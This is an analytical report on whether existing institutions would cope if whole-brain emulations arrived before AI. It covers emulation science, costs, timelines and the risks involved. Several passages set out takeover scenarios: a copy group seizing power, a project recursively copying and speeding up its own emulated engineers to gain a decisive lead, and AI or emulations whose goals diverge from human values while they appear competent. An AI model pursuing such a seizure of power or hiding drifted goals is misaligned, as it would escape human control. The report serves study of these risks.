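# If brain emulations came before AI, would existing institutions produce a good enough outcome for humanity?

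## The claim and the argument for it

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a mind into software. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as that person would. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), the notice for a meeting of neuroscientists and computing specialists, describes the goal of one-to-one modelling of the brain's function as a formidable but apparently well-defined engineering problem. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a technical roadmap that is still the standard reference. A running software copy of a person is called an emulation, though some writers say "upload" or "em" instead.

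Brain emulation does not require knowing how the brain thinks. The economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) compares it to porting a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language of the code can port it without knowing how the program does its job. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small parts such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Researchers would learn how the state of each kind of part changes in response to its neighbours. They would then record every part of a real brain, including its state and connections, and run a model of the whole. If the model of each part is good enough, the whole should respond to the world roughly as the original person did.

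A brain also needs something to see and touch. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, quotes a 2013 paper by Eth and colleagues that lists four necessary technologies: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings. Hanson thought an emulation with no link to the world would probably go mad, and so would one that got some detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. Crude eyes and fingers might be enough, though, for an emulation that wrote novels or did mathematics.

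Once such a model runs, it is a file, and its owner can do with it what people do with files. The owner can pause it, save it, and restore it after an accident. A firm could save a contract lawyer on her best morning and start that same morning a thousand times, each time with a different case on the desk. Each copy would be ready to work at once, with no childhood and no law school to pay for. The model can also run fast. Speed-up is the number of hours an emulation experiences per hour of clock time, and Hanson imagined emulations at a speed-up of about 260, in bodies 7 millimetres tall, under an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day. (His sketch assumed computers built from molecular machinery, which do not exist.)

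### What the claim says

The claim is that if brain emulations came before AI, ordinary institutions would bring humanity to a satisficing outcome without a miracle. "AI" here means only software that is not copied from any brain and that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Three other terms also need fixed definitions, because the claim would be easy to defend or to ridicule if their meanings shifted.

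The term "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s to describe choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. For example, someone looking for a flat satisfices if they decide what would be acceptable and take the first flat that qualifies, instead of viewing every flat in the city. An outcome for humanity satisfices if it meets a stated threshold for "good enough", even if a better outcome was possible. Showing that another path would have gone better therefore does not refute the claim, but the claim needs a clear threshold.

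Ordinary institutions are the states, courts, elections, firms, markets and treaties that exist now, together with the reforms they usually manage. Governments have extended the vote, invented income taxes and signed arms-control treaties, so they could also create a new tax or a new kind of legal person. "Without a miracle" means that success doesn't require a kind of feat that no one has ever achieved, such as specifying human values exactly in a machine or uniting all governments at once.

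The miracle clause rules out, among other things, relying on a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world that can prevent any rival from arising. Some people who hope for emulations expect them to found one, which could then hold back AI for as long as safety research took. That might work, but no government or alliance has ever held such a position, so anyone who relies on it is no longer defending the claim about ordinary institutions.

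### Why people might be easier than machines

A contrast between two ways to get a mind into a computer motivates the claim. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online study guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes the two ways as developing intelligent algorithms and replicating a human brain in great detail.

A mind built by the algorithmic route might want almost anything. If Anyone Builds It's *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on AI risk, argues that its makers could not solve this by bringing it up kindly, as parents do, because babies are not blank slates. People take love, humour and anger at a shove for granted because human brains share so much, and lessons about kindness work on a child because the child already has such a brain, which an AI lacks. A good outcome therefore depends on somebody getting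 the AI's goals right, which on this view nobody knows how to do.

An emulation would inherit the psychology that humans share, along with the scanned person's memories of their mother and worries about money. Courts, employers and tax offices have centuries of experience with people like that. Hanson used this similarity to argue against the fear that emulations would revolt. He wrote that short people could in principle rise up tonight and kill all the tall people, but they don't, partly because blond people might be next and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He concluded that emulations should live, work, lend and trade among everyone else, under the same rules.

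Supporters of the emulation route have also compared two possible worlds. In one, scientists build an AI that they sincerely believe is friendly and connect it to the internet. If they are wrong, there may be nothing left to stop it. In the other, they emulate a thousand engineers, psychologists, philosophers and business people. If a few of these turn out to be sociopaths, the rest can act together against them. Safety for an AI also has to go into the design, so somebody must control how every dangerous project proceeds. For emulations, much of the work could consist of preparing laws and institutions before the technique succeeds, which governments at least know how to attempt.

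Econlib (2016), replying to Hanson's later writing on a society of emulations, argued that biological humans (people still living in their original bodies and brains) will remain in charge of politics and business as long as the new minds are psychologically like robots. If the minds are psychologically human, it argued, they would probably do terrible things. This is a serious objection, and history gives it some support, since people with human motives carried out every coup and every war of conquest. Institutions have contained people fairly well when each person has one body, dies within about a century, and takes some twenty years to raise and train, but an emulation would have the same motives without those limits. The claim starts from the fact that emulations begin as people, but the argument still has to show that institutions can cope when those people can multiply overnight.

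### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Emulations can arrive before AI.
2. Emulations keep the motives of the people they came from.
3. Markets leave biological humans provided for.
4. Governments stay in charge and adapt.
5. No group of copies takes over, and competition does not erase what people value.
6. The resulting world handles AI when it comes.

In 1994, Hanson expected brain emulations to come before AI because he thought designing intelligence could be one of the hardest tasks people ever face, while computers would keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone understood the brain. It would then become possible to port a brain to a computer before anyone could design an intelligence. This argument assumed that AI would be hard, and Hanson noted that many AI researchers disagreed with him at the time.

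The same ignorance seems to protect human motives, because engineers who don't know how a brain produces its wants cannot easily give it new ones. Failures should also be easy to notice, since a botched emulation is more likely to be visibly deranged than to be competent with subtly changed goals. The makers of an AI can trade safety for speed and still have a working product, whereas an emulation that works at all is probably close to its original. 80,000 Hours accepts that similar motives are likely but doubts whether they would last in so strange an environment, and adds that humans can be selfish and cruel to begin with. Hanson himself raised the further worry that someone with very little understanding of the brain could apply crude changes, like the effect of a drug, and rerun the same mind from the same saved state until one of the changes worked.

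The optimistic argument about livelihoods is that a world full of cheap, skilled workers would be enormously rich, and that in Hanson's economic model people with property share in this wealth even as wages fall. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same study guide, summarises Bostrom's view of what happens to people without property: owners of capital become very wealthy, and everyone else may depend on charity or redistribution. For most of the world's population, then, this premise depends largely on politics.

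Governments would have to act at a difficult time, because Hanson expected voters to react to "machine-people" at least as badly as they react to foreign workers. He advised politicians under pressure to tax emulations and their copies and give the money to those who lose out. He thought a ban would be worse, since without something like world government the technique would appear in another country. Total wealth would rise, so a deal that left nearly everyone better off should exist. Although Hanson wanted the transition to happen sooner, he acknowledged that political systems have often failed to find such deals and could well fail again.

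The premise about copies covers two dangers. One is a seizure of power by a copy group, meaning many emulations copied from one person that act for the group's shared aims. The other is value drift, a change in what a population of minds wants, which involves no violence and could happen while a government stayed in office and every law was obeyed. If a handful of capable people are willing to be copied without limit and to work for very low wages, their copies will fill most jobs, and the typical mind will soon have their values. Hanson expected this, and expected later rounds of competition to remove any "frills" that gave no competitive advantage. He thought value drift might be very fast among emulations.

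Emulations would only delay AI. Hanson's essay stops when somebody builds AI, because he found it too hard to predict what would happen after that. 80,000 Hours observes that humanity might then face two dangerous transitions instead of one, so the total risk could be higher if emulations came first. Whether it is higher depends on what the emulations and their governments do before AI arrives.

### What the premises come to together

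Each premise sounds fairly likely when somebody states it alone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an 85% chance of being true and that they are independent of one another. The chance that all six are true is then

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38,

or 38%. To be 90% sure of the whole chain, someone would have to be more than 98% sure of every link.

That figure includes the premise that emulations arrive first, which the claim takes as given. An estimate of whether institutions would cope if emulations did come first should leave that premise out. The other five premises, at 85% each, give about 44%. Whether emulations can come first doesn't affect whether the claim is true, though it matters a great deal for what anyone should do about it.

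The premises are also not independent. If emulations keep human motives, governments can govern them more easily. If governments stay in charge, they can feed people whom markets leave destitute, restrain a copy group, and slow down a reckless AI project. Suppose the premises about order and motives have an 85% chance each, and each of the other four has a 95% chance provided that all those before it hold. The chance that all six hold is then about 59%. In other cases, one premise holding can make another less likely. The unrestrained copying that would make the world rich would also let a few extreme characters crowd out everyone else, so the conditions that favour the premise about livelihoods may be bad for the premise about values. Without information about how the premises depend on one another, the chance that all six hold, at 85% each, could be anywhere from 10%, if their failures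 never overlap, to 85%, if they all fail together.

The outcome could also be acceptable even if a step in the argument fails. For example, markets might leave most people with nothing while a competent state pays them all a pension. The 38% is the chance that this particular argument succeeds under its assumptions, which is lower than the chance that things turn out acceptably. The calculation is useful mainly as a warning that a conclusion may not be probable when it depends on six steps that are each only probable.

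### How good is good enough

People who disagree about the claim sometimes have different thresholds in mind for a good enough outcome. The table distinguishes four, each of which includes the ones above it.

| Threshold | An outcome that just misses it |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives | A war between states and copy groups kills everyone |
| Biological humans are no worse off | Humanity survives, but people without property go hungry |
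| Emulations also have lives worth living | Comfortable pensioners live off billions of wretched copies |
| The future keeps most of its possible value | Everybody alive is content, but rigid rulers close off far better futures for good |

Econlib called Hanson's scenario very bright because biological humans would enjoy immense prosperity. It also said that emulations, if they are conscious, would have hard or even hellish lives, but it doubted that they would be conscious at all. On those assumptions, the outcome is easily good enough for biological humans. Whether it is good enough if emulations' welfare also counts depends on whether they are conscious, which no economic forecast can settle. Hanson sidestepped that question in 1994, writing that an emulation must act as if it feels and that many people will therefore believe it does.

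The most demanding threshold has its own difficulty, which is that digital people do not age or die. 80,000 Hours points out that their values could therefore stay in place for a very long time, in the worst cases through a stable totalitarian regime. Death has always helped ordinary institutions by eventually removing even the most secure dictators.

"Humanity" is also ambiguous. If emulations count as human, then humanity survives in a world with trillions of them and no biological people. That is probably not what most readers mean by an acceptable outcome, so the second threshold, which is about people with bodies, is the natural one for judging a claim about what institutions would do for the people they now serve. The other three thresholds still matter for deciding how reassuring the answer is.

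### A weaker view that many people held

A preference for emulations over AI is much easier to defend than the claim, and many more people have held it. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The vast majority believed that emulation would allow a safer transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to accounts of post-Summit workshops from around that time, participants unanimously wanted emulations to come first. These were small gatherings of people already worried about AI, so the poll is weak evidence of expert opinion at large.

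Preferring that emulations come first only requires thinking that humanity's chances are better that way than if AI comes first. Someone who puts those chances at 30% with emulations first and 10% with AI first should certainly prefer emulations, but should also reject the claim, because a 30% chance means ordinary institutions will probably fail. A person could hold the preference simply out of fear of AI, but to accept the claim they would also need some confidence in parliaments and markets.

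Later proposals for emulation rely on institutions even less. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan to produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. It presents emulating AI safety researchers and running them faster as a third option, alongside slowing AI down and making the researchers more productive. The hope is that the emulated researchers would quickly find a technical solution to the problem of AI's goals. The discussion barely covers how parliaments or labour markets would treat them.

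People can prefer that emulations come first and still doubt that anyone should work to bring them about. 80,000 Hours is unsure that speeding up the technique would be good overall. One of its concerns, which also troubled people at the early workshops, is that engineers might learn enough from the scans and models to build neuromorphic AI long before anyone could copy a whole person faithfully. Neuromorphic AI borrows the brain's methods without being a copy of anybody. It would have neither a human upbringing nor a full set of human emotions, and 80,000 Hours cites Bostrom's view that it would be less safe than other kinds of AI. Some of those who wanted emulations first could see no way to get them without producing neuromorphic AI sooner.

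## Brain emulation today, its cost, and whether it can precede AI

Copying a brain involves two largely separate tasks. One is scanning it to record how its neurons connect. The other is finding the rules by which neurons work, including how connections strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish as the brain learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on whether emulations could reduce the dangers of AI, compares a scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, which are the numbers set during training. The weights and the program that uses them are each useless without the other. Each person would need their own scan, but the rules are probably similar enough in everybody that most of the work of finding them would only need to be done once.

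*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. Its example of something that falls short is a chatbot trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

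### Worms, flies and mice

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand across printed micrographs. They have since mapped about ten individual worms. BAAIWorm (2024), one of the most advanced models of the worm, responds to its surroundings and crawls in a realistic zigzag, but it cannot learn and doesn't copy any particular worm.

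One reason researchers still can't emulate the worm is that its wiring alone doesn't determine its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Modellers therefore need recordings from living worms as well as wiring diagrams, and good recordings are scarce. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron detail. In the worm, the most recorded is about half, and a typical large dataset has 16-minute sessions with fewer than two measurements a second.

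Flies have much bigger brains, and researchers now have complete, proofread wiring diagrams for adults of both sexes. Models built on these diagrams predict how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming, though nobody has emulated a whole fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or roughly 2% of the brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

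The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But a human brain has 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each, mapping them all would cost $8.6 trillion. The same authors estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### What it would take to scan a person

Every scanning method with enough detail destroys the brain. Electron microscopes can show each synapse but reveal little about which proteins it contains, and those proteins affect how it behaves. Expansion microscopy uses a swelling gel to enlarge the tissue, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses and glowing labels can identify particular proteins. At the speed of the best recent demonstration, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to scan a human brain. By the memo's calculation,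 existing faster optics would cut this to 16,000 microscope-years, but nobody has yet combined them with the fine detail needed.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* contains two other estimates, from the researcher known as davidad. For the first, he assumed a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres, expanded elevenfold in each direction to a volume of 1.9 cubic metres. A microscope that covers 10,000 cubic microns a second would take about 190 trillion seconds to image it, so finishing in ten years would require some 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each. His cheaper option uses a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays.

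| Method | Machine time | Rough cost of equipment | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy (memo) | 190,000 microscope-years | $100 billion | Shows very little about proteins |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics (memo) | 16,000 microscope-years | $4 billion | Nobody has combined the parts |
| Expansion microscopy (davidad) | 6 million microscope-years | $120 billion | May not label enough kinds of protein |
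| Synchrotron X-rays (davidad) | 3,000 beamline-years | $3 billion | Works only if shape reveals the proteins |

The estimates differ so widely because they assume different machine speeds. The cheap ones, including the $3 billion route, also depend on a synapse's size and shape revealing its proteins, which nobody has shown. Davidad put the chance that proteins in the cell membrane will be a serious obstacle at about 70%. There is some encouraging evidence from mouse cortex, where researchers found that bigger synapses are reliably stronger.

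Even the cheaper version of expansion microscopy would be a large industrial project. A one-year scan would need 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, who would process the brain in about 1.2 million blocks. The project would be hard to hide, which affects how much warning governments would get.

### The missing rules for learning

Scientists have known for decades how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, but they know much less about how connections between neurons change over hours and days. Most existing models therefore keep every connection fixed. An emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn a new colleague's name. The discussion of davidad's plan compares such an emulation to H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. According to the memo, which is more pessimistic, the emulation probably would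 not stay coherent for long.

The rules are hard to find because researchers cannot watch a synapse in fine detail for a whole day. Their most detailed methods kill the tissue, so each sample gives one snapshot. They could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a known way, preserve them at a chosen moment and measure their chemistry. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many they would need. The brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and no one has tried to learn the full rules for any of them.

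More money would not remove the wait, because neurons take one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin. Slightly wrong rules might also alter the emulation's personality, as long-term drug use can alter a person's, so this gap affects whether emulations would have human motives as well as when they could arrive.

### Dates

In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, if somebody first emulates a brain of under a million neurons. The first human emulation would follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gives a median date of 2064, which falls inside that range.

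Even the human emulation Schons forecasts may not be enough for the claim, which is about copies of particular people who can hold a job. The memo's author interprets the forecast as describing a generic brain with fixed connections. Davidad's target is earlier, before 2040, but it assumes unlimited funding and no major surprises in the biology.

AI is much closer than brain emulation. In late 2026 it matches or exceeds skilled people at a good deal of mental work, including research, and it is improving quickly. The memo's author expects artificial general intelligence within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and sees almost no overlap between that range and the dates for emulation. Emulation would therefore come first only if AI development halted for a long time or neuroscience advanced surprisingly fast. If AI would otherwise arrive between 2031 and 2036, the halt would have to last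 at least 12 years even on Schons's main forecast, and more than 50 years on his latest dates.

A halt could be shorter if it left existing AI tools in use. They can already trace neurons through images, and better ones could design experiments. Schons doubts that such gains would multiply across the whole process, because tissue has to soak, swell and grow at its own pace. The memo estimates roughly how long the work would take if AI had already arrived and did all the thinking. Finding the rules would take 3 to 12 months, testing them on a mouse another 2 to 4, and scanning a human another 2 to 4, for a total of 7 to 20 months. Its author thinks everything might fit into six months if it all worked the first time. Emulations might therefore follow AI quite quickly, but the claim is about emulations that come before AI.

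### Could emulation research bring AI sooner?

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), an essay by TsviBT, expands on the old worry that emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI first. TsviBT accepts that a true emulation would be very helpful, but objects to what researchers would produce along the way.

The essay argues that researchers will be able to emulate pieces of a brain long before they can emulate a person, because some parts and processes are much harder to copy than others. A piece might be an accurate model of one neuron, or a patch of cortex that learns. Even if it couldn't talk and didn't resemble anybody, an AI company could enlarge it, train it and combine it with other software. The company would get some of what makes brains powerful without the rest of what makes people decent. The essay concludes that solving anywhere from 5% to 95%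 of the problem would be harmful, and that most projects that make progress will stop in that range.

A careful project could try to avoid this in several ways, but TsviBT doubts all of them. The work would be difficult to keep secret for the many years it would take. Copying brains without understanding them wouldn't help much, since anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a small piece of cortex. The project could leave out the rules for learning, but an emulation that stays accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a chatbot. It could also use machine learning to fill gaps in the biological data. The result might work well and still be less human, which would weaken the reason for wanting an emulation.

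Brain data might also help AI more directly. Laboratories would spend decades collecting expensive recordings before anyone scanned a whole human brain, and they would surely use those recordings in the meantime. Networks trained to imitate brain activity could pick up general ways of learning and reasoning, much as language models pick up knowledge by imitating text. Participants in the discussion of davidad's plan considered whether to train a large model to predict neural activity instead of words. One of them, the researcher Lisa Thiergart, worried that such a model might be powerful but not necessarily aligned with human values. Davidad thought this approach slightly better than imitating words, but still expected that it could go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

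Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI could be made safe, agreed in the replies to TsviBT's essay that a project aimed at a full human emulation would probably be harmful. But he defended brain mapping on its own, arguing that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm and that thousands of studies have already examined its circuits, so a complete map would add little that helps AI companies. A map also shows a brain at one moment, whereas the valuable secret is how it learns. He argued that copying a brain without understanding it would be hopelessly slow, and pointed out that no computer can run even the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine. A map could reveal the tangle of small cell groups behind human drives such as compassion, which AI developers mostly ignore and safety researchers would like to understand.

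Another reply was that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are advancing fast without help from neuroscience. A similar suggestion appears in notes for the davidad discussion. TsviBT answered that there would be no point in building emulations unless they had some ability that AI still lacks, and that creating this ability in a computer makes it available to others.

The dispute matters most to this report's claim if governments halt AI development, because emulations can probably come first only with a halt. Partial success at emulation would also be most dangerous then, since a leak from a brain laboratory could give a secret AI project the idea it was missing. The same leak may change little while AI companies are racing ahead.

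### What $100 million would buy

The memo also estimates the value of spending $100 million on emulation before AI arrives. It assumes that AI comes first, that governments then agree to a moratorium on further AI development, and that emulations take another 12 months to build. On these assumptions, the money would shorten those 12 months by about 0.3 months, or nine days.

Nine days matter only if the moratorium would have collapsed during them. Suppose that it has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. If *T* is the building time and Δ the time saved, the chance that the money makes the difference is about

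*h* Δ e^(−*hT*).

This is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, which gives Δ/(e*T*) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. A moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the most convenient fragility, so the author reduced the figure to 0.3%. He then gave a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all and a 10% chance that politics would permit a moratorium in that case. Finally, he supposed that getting emulations in time would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Together:

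0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003.

So $100 million would reduce the risk of extinction by about three in a million. The last three factors are guesses, and changing any of them tenfold changes the answer tenfold. The calculation also leaves out worlds where emulations precede AI, so it is mainly evidence about where to put money now and provides little evidence about how well institutions would cope in those worlds.

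The memo's estimate of the side effects is much more reassuring than TsviBT's essay. If neuroscience supplies about 3% of AI progress, and $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends in a year on the relevant kind of neuroscience, the spending would bring AI forward by roughly 0.03 × 0.07 of a year, which is less than a day. TsviBT would reply that neuroscience has contributed little so far because it hasn't got far. A past average can't rule out a large effect close to success. But $100 million wouldn't bring anyone close to success, so the memo's estimate seems more reliable for that sum.

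### How suddenly emulations would spread

If somebody gets an emulation working before AI, how fast the world then changes depends on whether the last obstacle was computing power, scanning or the model of how neurons work.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the change is gradual. Scans and models are already available by then, and everyone can watch the price fall. The first emulations run slowly on very expensive machines, several firms probably have them at about the same time, and employers use them for a few jobs before the rest.

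If scanning is the last required technology to be developed, there may already be plenty of computers to run emulations. Someone would still have to build thousands of microscopes and hire people to prepare the tissue, so governments would know about the project before it finished. Once the first scan was finished, however, its owner could make as many copies as the computers could run. The early population might then consist of many copies of a few people.

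Brain emulation would be most disruptive if a breakthrough in modelling were the last advance needed. The scans would already be in storage and the chips in data centres, and the breakthrough could come from one laboratory and fit in a file. A hardware surplus matters most in this case, because there would already be enough computing power to run many copies at once when the first emulation works. This would be hard to prepare for, since few people spend money guarding against a breakthrough they don't expect.

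The rules for learning currently look like the least certain part of the project, so this last case is worth taking seriously. But today's hardware surplus would be modest. The memo uses a forecast that computing power will equal 40 million H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, the whole stock could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of it could run 20. The surplus could be far larger by the 2040s. A treaty that halted AI might add to it by freeing data centre capacity, unless the treaty also limited the number of chips.

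In 2008 Hanson and Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued about how sudden the change could be. Their posts, "Emulations Go Foom" and "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", appear in a debate collection by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. Hanson expected the engineers behind the first emulation to look for shortcuts, checking each time that it stayed sane. He thought they would easily find efficiency gains of "several orders of magnitude", but that further gains would then quickly become hard to find.

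Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) argues that a billion-dollar brain emulation project might employ thousands of scientists and engineers of widely varying ability, and that those who saw it through to success would have learned things nobody else knew. According to a later summary of the post, once emulations were fast enough, the project could copy its own engineers and run them faster than human speed. These copies would improve the software, allowing the project to run more and faster copies, which would improve it further. The project could also find new ways to raise money and acquire resources.

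On today's numbers, Hanson is right that the first emulations would add little to a staff of thousands. A project with 1% of the world's AI chips could run 20 emulations at about five times human speed, doing the work of roughly 100 people. But if easy improvements cut the computing needed per emulation by a factor of 1,000, the same chips would run 20,000 emulations, doing the work of 100,000 people. Hanson's forecast of large early gains therefore helps Shulman's case. Who is right depends on whether such a large workforce could keep finding improvements after the easy ones ran out, and whether rivals could catch up in the meantime.

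Hardware limits how fast emulations can run more tightly than how many can run. All the chips in an emulation must finish each step and exchange signals before the next step begins. At 100 times human speed, they would have about a microsecond per step, roughly the time a single message takes to cross the network and return. Such hardware therefore could not reach Hanson's speed-up of 260.

### From $16,000 an hour to $50

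The price of an emulation gives another way to estimate how much warning institutions would have. The memo puts the cost of running one at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. This is the rent for 10,000 to 40,000 chips at $2 each per hour, and it covers an hour on the clock, whatever the emulation's speed. The project needs so many chips mainly to hold the data about 170 trillion synapses in memory, so running faster does not require more of them. At five times human speed, the emulation experiences five hours for each hour of rent:

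$20,000 ÷ 5 = $4,000 and $80,000 ÷ 5 = $16,000 per experienced hour.

The lower figure is slightly too optimistic. By the memo's timings, each step would take about 23 microseconds on 10,000 chips, but running at five times human speed allows only 20. The emulation could run at most about 4.4 times human speed, which brings the cost to roughly $4,600. All of these numbers are provisional, because Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices with the detailed calculations, and nobody has tested a simulation of this kind at this scale. In 2024 a much simpler model of 86 billion neurons ran on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of real time.

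To compete with a worker who costs $50 an hour, the price would have to fall by a factor of 80 to 320. The number of halvings this takes is

log₂(4,000 ÷ 50) ≈ 6.3 and log₂(16,000 ÷ 50) ≈ 8.3,

or about six to eight. How long that lasts depends on how fast costs fall. The rates in the table are only illustrations.

| Cost halves every | Time from $4,000 to $50 | Time from $16,000 to $50 |
|---|---|---|
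| 2 years | 13 years | 17 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | 8 years |
| 3 months | 19 months | 25 months |

Governments could have a decade or more between the first emulation and cheap ones if progress depended on better chips, but they might have only two years if it depended on better software. A factor of 320 is about two and a half orders of magnitude, within the early gains that Hanson expected to be easy. However, the memo's cost estimate already includes some of those gains, because it assumes that the software skips inactive synapses and uses less precise arithmetic. Without such savings, an emulation would need 400,000 to a million chips.

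Emulations would also matter before their cost fell to $50 an hour. Two halvings earlier, at $200 an hour, they would compete with specialists who cost that much, and an army or an investment fund might pay thousands for copies of one exceptional person. Lawmakers therefore couldn't safely wait until emulations were cheap enough to affect ordinary wages.

Institutions would probably get one earlier signal, a successful mouse emulation. A scan destroys the brain, so a project that recorded the wrong chemical details could not go back for them, and any sensible team would test the whole process on mice first. If a mouse emulation learned a maze as well as the original mouse, that would show that the rules for learning were basically right. The main visible obstacle left would be scanning a person, which takes about a year with 16,000 microscopes. A government that began drafting laws on copying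 and ownership only when the first human emulation was running would have wasted that year.

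## Whether emulations would keep human motives

The argument for relying on ordinary institutions also assumes that emulations would keep human motives, because courts, payrolls and elections work on people who want certain things and fear others. A successful mouse emulation would show much less about whether emulations keep such motives than about whether they can learn.

The argument that emulations would keep human motives is that motives depend on the state of the brain, so a faithful copy should have them too. Suppose a project scans an accountant who has never stolen from a client because she would be ashamed to, likes being trusted, needs the salary and doesn't want to go to prison. Her emulation should wake up with all of these reasons. Her conscience would need no adjustment, but institutions would have to adapt pay and punishment. A salary could buy computing time or support her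 children, and a court could fine an emulation or pause it.

Hanson expects our descendants to differ from us in habits and attitudes as much as we differ from our ancestors. According to a reply on Econlib, human nature looks largely constant, and Shakespeare's characters seem more credible than those in modern fiction. Both could be right, since opinions about marriage may change over the centuries while ambition and shame persist, and institutions rely mostly on motives like these.

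But Shakespeare's characters had one body and one life each, and some motives may work differently without those limits. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. An emulation who takes the first view and has a recent backup may not be very afraid of deletion, even if her psychology is exactly what it was before the scan.

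### Bostrom's three advantages

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers three reasons for thinking emulations would be safer than AI. *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the book's online study guide, summarises these reasons and his doubts.

One argument for developing emulations before AI is that people would understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's, because they have long experience of what humans are good and bad at. Bostrom finds this plausible for an unaltered emulation. However, knowing what a person can do is different from knowing how she will respond to changes meant to make her smarter. A competent and careful team might design an AI that stayed understandable as it changed.

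The transition might also be slower. Bostrom sees no clear reason to expect this, though he suggests that emulations would use computers less efficiently than AI and might outdo people only in speed and numbers. A slower transition would leave more time to keep control, but it would also make several powers more likely to end up competing, which he doubts is desirable. Defenders of ordinary institutions should be less troubled by that, because those institutions already consist of competing powers.

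The remaining reason is that emulations would inherit human motives. Bostrom grants that they are more likely to have humanlike motives than an AI that might value only paperclips. But he objects that the motives may not survive the copying, and that human motives are not especially safe even if they do.

### Useful copies that are not quite the same person

An emulation may need to be more accurate to preserve a person's character than to do their job. A law firm that rents an emulated contract lawyer can check her contracts, but it can't cheaply test whether she would still refuse to hide a document from a court, and it has little reason to pay for such a test. Developers would therefore be tempted to stop improving the emulation once customers stopped noticing the improvements.

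One way to get that far is to use machine learning to fill gaps in the biology. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* imagines an emulation that behaves just like a human over 30 seconds but slowly diverges, because the parts that learn are not human. Such an emulation might do very well in a job interview. The essay also argues that training software to be useful is much easier than training it to be humanlike or good.

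The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition gives a biological reason to worry about errors in an emulation's learning rules, which govern how connections in the brain change over time. Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment signalling can tolerate errors. The learning machinery seems more delicate. Some antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. The memo therefore compares slightly wrong learning rules to chronic drug use, which leaves a person recognisable but changes how they learn and feel. In a worse case, the emulation would be effectively drunk or insane.

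A small error shared by every emulation could do more damage than a large error in one emulation, which people would notice. Institutions already govern people who take antidepressants, drink heavily or have had head injuries, so they might also cope with errors that differed from one emulation to the next. But emulations would probably all share one set of learning rules, so a mistake in those rules that slightly dulled guilt would dull it in the entire population. Societies cope with callous people largely because most people are not callous. The hope that a thousand emulated professionals could restrain a few sociopaths among them also depends on most of the thousand not being callous.

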